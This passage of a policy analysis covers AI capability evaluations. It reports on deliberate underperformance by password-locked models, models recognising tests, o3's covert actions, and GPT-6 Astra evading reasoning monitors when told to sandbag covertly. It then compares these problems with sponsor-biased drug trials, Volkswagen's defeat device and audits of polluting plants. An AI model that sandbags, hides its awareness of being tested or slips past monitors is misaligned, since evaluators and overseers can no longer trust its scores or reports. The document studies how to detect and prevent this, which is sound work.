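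The team then had 80 more hours and could also train the models. After fine-tuning on one correct demonstration, Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was deliberately underperforming from 25% to 96%. But it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, clearing a model it had previously caught. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

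After the exercise, the researchers tried the missing test. One hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Prompts and answers | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; many false alarms on honest models |
| Changing the prompt | Prompts and answers | Oak gained 8 points on hacking; some honest models gained more than Cedar |
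| Probes that look for signs of deception in internal activity | Model internals | Correct signal on Cedar; double negatives caused false alarms |
| Training on one correct example of the tested task | Fine-tuning | Recovered full performance from Cedar and Oak; also improved some honest models |
| Training on a different task | Fine-tuning | Usually worked on Cedar; failed on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No improvement |

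The results partly support Redwood Research's argument that ordinary training is likely to remove sandbagging that affects many tasks, while deliberate weakness on only a few tasks should stand out against the model's other abilities. Cedar was easy to unlock, since a demonstration of almost any task improved its performance on the others. Oak's weakness looked suspicious, but the blue team could not distinguish its failed tool calls from those of an honest small model.

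Redwood Research also suggests checking whether a model performs below the trend set by earlier models. The developer can do this best because it has results from smaller models and earlier snapshots. Cedar would still be a difficult case because its mistakes came from imitating a real model and so looked natural.

### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

One demonstration was enough to stop both sandbagging models from underperforming, but it also raised the score of a model that was not sandbagging by 10 points on difficult science questions. The blue team therefore could not treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should focus for now on using training to remove possible sandbagging.

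This is often enough for a safety decision. If a model scores 30% before such training and 60% afterwards, the decision-maker should use 60%, whether the first score was low because of sandbagging or ordinary under-elicitation. The cause still matters, because a developer that hid the ability has deceived its evaluators, and a model that hid it unprompted may be untrustworthy in other ways.

Testers also have to check that the training revealed an ability instead of teaching one. In the UK exercise, most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after a single demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. The blue team also chose the stage of training that scored highest on the test itself, which could make the gains look larger than they would on new tasks. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with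 only 13 from the password.

The exercise is too small to give a detection rate. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, only one blue team took part, and the tests had clear right answers. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons, which Taylor and colleagues warn might resist training-based elicitation.

### When the model recognises the test

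O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* takes its title from models' growing ability to detect when someone is testing them. This ability makes sandbagging harder to rule out, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it than in real use.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging before OpenAI released it in April 2026. OpenAI says Apollo made clear to the model that a high score might get its release blocked or its abilities removed. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on one test, both with and without this penalty. On another, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

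Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the penalty showed moderate or strong signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment. In some, the model called it a sandbagging test. None of the samples without the penalty showed such signs.

GPT-5.5 answered almost all of those questions correctly, so it did not hold back on them, but it might still hold back elsewhere. The penalty seems to have revealed that the questions were a test of honesty, and a model that recognises such a test could pass it and still underperform on a virology test with no obvious trap.

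The awareness that the model expressed cannot explain the whole result. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model's accuracy on those samples would be

$$1 - \frac{0.4}{48} \approx 99.2\%.$$

The remaining doubt is therefore whether the model was aware without saying so. Anthropic found evidence of this in Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning showed awareness in 0.8% of cases, while its internal activity showed unexpressed awareness in 6.5%.

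Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, such as concealing relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. The experiment measured deception, not sandbagging, but it is a good reason to doubt reassuring results from a model that recognises the test.

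A correlation is much weaker evidence. Apollo Research, in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, withdrew its earlier view that a correlation clearly showed GPT-5 behaving honestly because it recognised the tests. In the same analysis, GPT-5 took covert actions in an average of 2.5% of cases across 24 test environments, compared with 28.4% for its helpful-only version. Testers should therefore check helpful-only versions for sandbagging too.

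### Results from newer models

Apollo Research found evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to its *Scheming research*. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed so far.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed much less awareness of being tested than GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware or might only show its awareness less. The news site Forkast noted that the model reasoned about grading more often than its predecessor at the same level of effort, and concluded that it had learned to keep its awareness internal. But the testers could see that reasoning, so it does not establish that the model was hiding anything.

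The signs of awareness were common again in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found them in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra showed them in 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test for deception and sabotage, and could read Astra's reasoning on two of those days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

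OpenAI then tested whether it would notice if Astra did sandbag. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model monitored their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

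Part of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which also has access to a model's answers and actions, did little better. It missed almost all of both models' sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, and caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging on the programming tasks when Astra was told to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

These tests measured what Astra could do when told to, and they do not show that it sandbags unprompted. When Astra was told only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it did not hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also found that Astra could not conceal the reasoning it needed for difficult mathematics. But giving a wrong answer may take little written reasoning, and UK AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning.

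### What each party can rule out

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can prove that a developer tested weakly, but cannot rule out sandbagging. In the first phase of the UK exercise, the blue team could not rule it out even with access to the weights. Reasoning traces help, but the Astra results show that a trace with no sign of sandbagging is no longer strong evidence that a model did its best.

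Outside evaluators do not always get access to a model's reasoning traces. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used them in evaluations since GPT-5. METR had Sol's raw reasoning in June, but Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it lacked access to Sol's reasoning. UK AISI planned to monitor summaries of Astra's reasoning during its cyber tests, but found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long runs.

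Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need fine-tuning access, helpful-only models and a view of the model's internal activity. It also wants them to have any tool the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by dampening the relevant internal activity, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo's own work would benefit from the access it asks for, but the UK exercise independently supports its case for fine-tuning.

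A developer can run all these checks itself, but its word is not enough to show that it didn't tune the model to fail. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR accepted OpenAI's assurance on this point without verifying it. An outsider could make such an assurance more credible by choosing the tasks, writing the demonstrations and fine-tuning the model on the developer's servers. The developer would find it harder to prepare the model to fail tasks it had not seen.

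The demonstrations must show the specific ability being tested, because Oak's skill stayed hidden after training on everything else. For a dangerous task, that means finding an expert to write a correct solution and keeping that solution secure. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works, and that nobody may be able to write a good demonstration for open-ended research. If the developer refuses fine-tuning access or no suitable demonstration exists, the evaluator should report that it could not rule out sandbagging, and the safety decision should include a larger margin.

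## Lessons from drug trials paid for by their sponsors

Drug companies have long tested their own products and sent the results to a regulator, so researchers have had time to measure how this distorts the evidence. A trial's sponsor, usually the drug's maker, organises and pays for it. Sponsors tend to get the results they want, but the size of this bias depends on how much of the trial they control and on who sees the full record.

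### The company tests and the regulator checks

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must first test it, then send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the agency's *Development & Approval Process*. The company designs the trials, pays for them and recruits the doctors who run them.

Before a company first tests a drug in people, the FDA has 30 days to review its application, according to Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida. The company must then report serious side effects and any new protocol, the written plan for a trial. Some commenters on the FDA's rules argued that the agency should not stop a trial for scientific weaknesses alone. The FDA replied that it has the authority and the responsibility to review a study's design.

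After a trial, FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the data, according to the FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved*. They can reanalyse individual patients' records, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trial. European regulators can also request patients' records, but GMP Compliance's *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* reports that companies usually submit aggregated figures, which reviewers cannot break down. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run a pilot on patient-level data, and a proposed EU reform would have companies submit it routinely.

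Cost is one reason companies still run the trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a median of $21.4 million for a company-funded phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. Trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. The company also knows the drug best and controls the supply. PLOS Blogs' *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* reports that the makers of the heart drug tafamidis have not supplied it for trials of possible competitors. Researchers at Germany's health technology agency estimate that buying the drug would add €40 million a year to the cost of a medium-sized trial.

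### How much sponsorship changes the results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

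The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. A reviewer who checked only whether the sponsor followed good procedure would have missed the problem.

These comparisons cannot show how much of the difference is due to bias, because companies may choose to test better drugs. PLOS Blogs also points out that the Cochrane review does not precisely define sponsorship or distinguish between its types or amounts.

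A more direct method is to compare what companies told the regulator with what appeared in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Turner and colleagues, did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in a form that suggested success and only 3 appeared as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the published results than in the full record.

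Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten of the older negative trials. Inflation of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. The problem persisted, however. The FDA had seven trials of one of the drugs, vilazodone, and journals published both of the positive trials but none of the five negative ones.

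### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, so that differences in results couldn't be explained by companies testing better drugs. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

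The calculation is easiest to follow with a drug and a placebo (a dummy pill). In trials sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to the placebo, a gap of 16 points. In other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the gaps, or 14 points. Oostrom estimated the average effect across 509 published trials with the equation

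$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + X_{ij}\gamma + G_{d(i),p(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how well the drug in group $i$ of trial $j$ did, usually relative to the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective treatment. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 otherwise. $X_{ij}$ adjusts for the publication year and the rating scale, $G$ gives each drug in each pairing its own baseline, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The sponsorship effect, $\beta$, was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average difference between treatments of 0.35.

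Most of the effect seems to come from unpublished trials. When Oostrom added estimates of the missing trials, the effect fell by about 50% to 90%, depending on how many were missing. Differences in dose, length, size and patients explained only 4% of the effect, though that figure is very uncertain and the data did not cover every way to design a trial favourably.

A broader review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), found less bias. It combined evidence on 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. But treatments looked 12% better on average in trials where the funder was likely to have influenced the work. This suggests that paying for a trial matters less than controlling its design, analysis or reporting. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason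 for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt) cites a survey of three major journals in which company-funded trials were more likely to use blinding and to post their results on a public registry.

### What registration changed

A trial registry records that a trial exists before anyone knows its result, so outsiders can notice if the result never appears. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials whose sponsors did not register them before enrolling patients.

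Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Among registered trials, the effect was close to zero. But only 12% of the sample was registered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials was borderline statistically significant. Attitudes to openness were also changing, and in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring sponsors to report results. Registration probably helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from the other changes.

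Sponsors normally have to submit trial results to the registry within a year of completing the main data collection, but many still break this rule. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports that 29.6% of eligible trials had no results on the registry. In March 2026, the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of the duty. According to TranspariMED (2026), which campaigns for the release of trial results, most of the institutions had never heard from the FDA about it before. The FDA can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but Oostrom cites a 2020 investigation that found the agency had never imposed a fine.

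### How a trial can favour its sponsor

Each of the main ways to bias a drug trial has a counterpart in capability testing. The third column of the table is based on the assumption that the developer would prefer a low score.

| Choice in a drug trial | Effect | Similar choice in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the drug with a weak rival, or give the rival in too low a dose | The sponsor's drug looks better | Give the model a poor scaffold or a small token budget, or compare its users with an unusually skilled control group |
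| Emphasise whichever outcome came out well | A failed trial looks successful | Count only complete attacks, so that a model that finishes 31 of 32 steps scores zero |
| Leave unfavourable trials unpublished | Readers see mostly successes | Leave out the snapshot, scaffold or run with the highest score |
| Run a trial too small or short to reveal harm | The drug looks safe | Make only a few attempts, or stop while the score is still rising |

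Oostrom found that sponsors tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a study of trials on the American registry, found that fewer than a quarter compared the treatment with another active treatment at all.

A sponsor can publish a failed trial and still hide the failure by emphasising a favourable outcome. The FDA judged two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine to be negative, but Turner and colleagues found that the published account reported statistically significant results for both.

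Small trials are especially likely to miss rare harms. In Oostrom's sample, the average treatment group had 100 patients and the average trial lasted nine weeks. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000 during that time, there is a 90% chance ($0.999^{100}$) that nobody in a group of 100 will have it. A harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a nine-week trial. Small trials can also mislead about benefits. Applied Clinical Trials describes an FDA report on 22 products that had promising results in mid-stage trials but not in larger ones.

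### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug company usually wants to find a benefit and has reason not to find harm. A developer making a safety decision has a similar reason not to find a high capability score when it would mean delay or costly safeguards. Most of the drug evidence, however, is about benefits. The Cochrane review found only four papers that compared results on harms. In those papers, sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true ratio could easily be above or below one. The drug evidence therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much a developer's interests might lower a capability score.

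Individual cases show that a sponsor can understate harm. When outside researchers reanalysed the patient data from GlaxoSmithKline's trial of paroxetine in adolescents, they found no benefit over a placebo and serious harms that the original publication had played down.

Companies can also have a reason to find that a treatment has no benefit. Oostrom describes Pfizer's trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression that competed with its drug Zoloft. The trial found the remedy ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest advocates did not expect it to help them. A developer could get a similarly reassuring result by testing a model on tasks much harder than those a real attacker would need to complete.

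Weak testing also has opposite consequences for drug companies and AI developers. If a drug works but the trial has only a 60% chance of showing it, the company has a 40% chance of losing its product, which gives it good reason to run a better trial. If a model has a dangerous capability and the test has a 60% chance of finding it, the developer has a 40% chance of going ahead without the safeguards the model needs.

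Non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, are a closer comparison because sloppy work can hide a real difference and so help the sponsor. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, notes that company-sponsored trials are particularly likely to report favourable results when they use this design. Sloppy testing could likewise hide a real difference between AI models and help a developer qualify for the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models.

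Some drug trials guard against this by giving one group an established drug. If that drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial probably could not have detected a benefit. AI testers could try their elicitation methods on a model with a known hidden ability, such as one of the password-locked models described earlier. If the methods did not recover that ability, a low score on the new model would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Passing this check would not prove that the methods could find every hidden ability.

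A capability evaluation can also go out of date even if the model's weights have not changed, because better scaffolds and cheaper computation can increase what people get from the model. A trial of Prozac from the 1980s, by contrast, still describes the same molecule. AI regulators therefore have even more reason to keep checking than the FDA, which oversees a drug for as long as it is on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

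Cost is a weaker reason for leaving tests to the developer in AI than it is for drug trials. The more expensive set of 355 hacking runs described earlier would cost $426,000 in computation, about 2% of the cost of a typical company-funded phase 3 trial. Access is a harder problem, because nobody can buy a helpful-only version of a closed model to test independently, as researchers usually can with an approved drug.

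### Which safeguards carry over

A protocol fixed in advance would stop a developer from changing the standard after seeing the score. It should name the adversary, the capability threshold, the minimum effort, the scoring rules and the stopping conditions, and let testers do more than the minimum. It should not list every prompt and tool, because good elicitation depends on responding to failures. OpenAI said it had pre-registered thresholds for its gpt-oss tests but did not share them. If it had filed them with a regulator before testing, someone outside the company could have checked that it kept to them.

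The developer should also register each planned test and report every result, including the highest score, before the safety decision. A deadline a year later, as for drugs, would be too late for a model that is already public. The registry could keep dangerous details confidential. Registration would reveal that a planned test had gone unreported, but not that a test was weak or that the developer never planned one. It may therefore help less with AI than it seems to have helped with antidepressants, where unpublished trials probably caused most of the bias.

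Regulators need the raw data as well as the plan. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials, 303 of them funded only by companies. Full protocols were available for 92% of those 303, but the data were openly available for only one trial. In capability testing, the raw data are the complete transcripts and logs, including those from abandoned set-ups. The EU Code requires five samples per evaluation, which is far less than this.

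The power to refuse approval may matter most, because it gives companies a reason to disclose all their evidence. Turner and colleagues treat the FDA's files as the complete record because companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. Journals had no such power, and they received or published a misleading selection of the same trials. American state laws give officials no equivalent power over AI models.

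A regulator with this power would need a different rule from the FDA's for weighing results. The FDA approved vilazodone with two positive trials out of seven because it asks whether there is enough good evidence that a drug works. For a dangerous capability, one confirmed success using means available to the adversary can be enough to require safeguards, no matter how many failed attempts the developer also reports.

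## Lessons from vehicle emissions tests and pollution audits

Car makers and factories want pollution tests to give the lowest possible results, and an AI developer may want the same from capability tests when its model is close to a capability threshold. Emissions testing is therefore a closer guide than drug trials to how a developer's tests could go wrong. Researchers have also run a randomised experiment on who should choose and pay pollution auditors.

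### A car that recognised its test

In an official laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Software in the car can recognise the sequence because it is always the same. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche put such software in some of their diesel cars. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and made them less effective in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

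The project that exposed the problem was meant to convince European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to do this by testing diesel cars sold in the United States, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The award for the project was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

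Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the three also went through the standard test cycle in a state laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies those two as Volkswagens. The third car was a BMW.

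| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads | Not tested |

The first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it had in the laboratory. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so a cold start could not explain the difference. The second Volkswagen met the limit when it cruised at a steady 120 km/h on flat roads, so a single short motorway trip might have missed the problem.

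Three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesel cars in general, and high readings did not prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the researchers submitted their report, it admitted using a "defeat device". DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company then told regulators about a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

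### Why the official tests missed it

American car makers had to certify that their vehicles met emissions standards, then test cars again after production under a programme they controlled, presumably at their own expense. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that the EPA also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or the makers' data. Neither the makers' programme nor the EPA's checks revealed a problem.

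Europe relied more on government testing before a car went on sale, but those tests also missed Volkswagen's software. An honest official running the standard cycle would have recorded the same low emissions as Volkswagen did, so independence was not enough. The tester also had to run the car in a way the software would not recognize as a test.

Regulators had reason to be suspicious before 2015. According to Yacobucci, in 1973 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices, and in 1998 it accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines of doing the same. But it was only after the 2015 case that the agency said it would stop relying exclusively on laboratory tests, as NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported.

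### What Europe changed

European officials were already preparing a road test before the scandal. The ICCT, the council that had commissioned the West Virginia study, combined data from 97 road trips in 15 modern diesel cars (ICCT, 2014). All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group on adding road tests to the approval of new cars.

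*The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reviews the reforms that followed. They included new test cycles, compulsory emissions checks on cars already in use and a role for third-party tests in enforcement. The Commission also gained enforcement powers, including the power to test cars itself and fine their makers.

The auditors welcomed the improvements in market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. However, *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*, a summary of their findings, warns that surveillance depends on how member states carry it out, that carmakers may find ways around the new tests, and that high costs may limit independent testing. *Ending the secrecy that allowed the car emissions scandal to flourish*, from the Greens/EFA political group in the European Parliament, complains that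 government experts working in private had introduced loopholes that would let cars emit more than double the legal limit.

The early evidence does not show whether the reforms narrowed the gap between emissions in tests and on the road. In February 2019, Agence Europe's *EU post-Dieselgate legislation is an improvement, not a panacea* reported that the reforms had done little for urban air quality and were not yet fully in force. City air is a poor measure of the gap because older cars stay on the road for years. It would be better to drive models approved before and after the change on the same roads and compare each car's emissions with its official result.

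### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone other than the company being tested chooses and pays the tester, which the Volkswagen case cannot show.

Under a scheme that began in 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three consecutive years, and could be disqualified for filing inaccurate reports.

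These safeguards did not keep the auditors honest. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent teams that repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not suspiciously low. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

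### What happened when the plants lost that choice

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, at first about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
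- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

To set the bonus, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant $p$:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Here $a_p$ is the auditor's reading, $b_p$ is the repeat reading and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the repeat readings. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

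The repeat visits made lying risky even though they covered only a fifth of the readings. If each reading was selected for a repeat independently, the chance that at least one of ten falsified readings would be repeated was 89% ($1 - 0.8^{10}$).

Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

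The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% received a closure warning or lost their electricity less than 10% of the time, while plants at more than ten times the limit faced these penalties more than 70% of the time.

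The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant.

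### When inspectors compete for customers

Letting drivers choose who inspects their cars can corrupt emissions testing, even when the government fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions inspections at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Many stations also earned money from repairs and servicing, so a strict inspector could lose far more than the inspection fee.

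Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. But because 93% of cars passed anyway, this small increase meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed. Stations that inspected only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, which supports the explanation that the other stations were lenient because they were competing for customers.

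Competition mainly affected cars from 2000 or earlier, because looser rules made it easier for mechanics to pass them by erasing fault records. It had little effect on newer cars, which faced stricter rules. This is another reason to fix an AI evaluation's scoring rules in advance.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where half of the local markets had only one inspection firm. When a rival entered a market, older vehicles became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass their overall inspection at an existing firm. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas increased by about 20%.

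Most of the effect of competition came with the first rival, which Barahona and colleagues argue explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already faced competition. Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before a known rival opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for leniency. The researchers recommend either giving each area to a single firm, chosen by public tender, or assigning drivers to particular stations.

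### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

Illinois's audit law bars a developer from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants the same protection for embedded evaluators. Such a ban removes the most obvious way to buy a favourable report. But the Illinois law still lets the developer choose the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the developer, as Gujarat's auditors had with their clients.

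Evaluators who work without pay face a similar problem because they need the developer's permission to test its next model. METR has openly criticised Anthropic's evidence and still received later assignments, so evaluators do not always lose access after a harsh report. However, another developer could look for a more accommodating evaluator.

A regulator could instead collect money from developers, randomly assign an evaluator to each model and pay a fixed fee from the common fund. Computing costs should have their own budget, because an evaluator who had to cover them from a fixed fee would lose money with every extra run and might stop while the score was still rising. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because only a few teams may be able to test a model for help with biological weapons. The regulator could still choose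 randomly among the qualified teams and let developers object only to a specific conflict of interest.

The evidence from Chile suggests that a larger supply of evaluators could make testing more lenient if developers choose among them. But if several evaluators test the same model and the decision-maker uses the highest valid score, a lenient team's low score cannot offset a thorough team's higher one.

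Outside testers may also work for clients with a stake in the results. Automotive Testing Technology International reported Fiat Chrysler's complaint that a plaintiffs' law firm appeared to have commissioned the West Virginia centre to test its diesel cars, and that the centre would not discuss its report. Testers who report a dangerous capability should therefore name whoever paid for the work, even if it was a critic of the developer, and give the regulator their method and data.

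Accurate reports also need consequences to change behaviour. In Gujarat, the plants that responded to better information were mostly those that risked severe penalties, but American state laws set only small fines for AI developers.

### Tests that a developer cannot prepare for

A public benchmark has the same weakness as a published driving cycle, because the developer knows what to expect. Evaluators can write new tasks, keep them private and vary the tools and wording. Even an honest developer needs unfamiliar tests, because an AI model may detect a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to detect the emissions test.

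The West Virginia researchers compared the same cars under two sets of conditions and found an unexplained difference, without having to know how Volkswagen's software worked. AI evaluators could similarly compare a model's test scores with its ordinary work. If customers' records showed that the model regularly found difficult security flaws, a low score on a similar test would be suspicious. The developer would have to share those records, and the comparison is not possible for skills that customers do not use.

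Secret testing is also harder with a closed AI model than with a car. Anyone can buy a car and test it, but a closed model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the requests and change the version that answers them. An evaluator can use ordinary accounts to test the public version without warning the developer, but will encounter its safeguards. Testing a helpful-only version requires the developer's cooperation, though the evaluator could still withhold the tasks until the tests begin.

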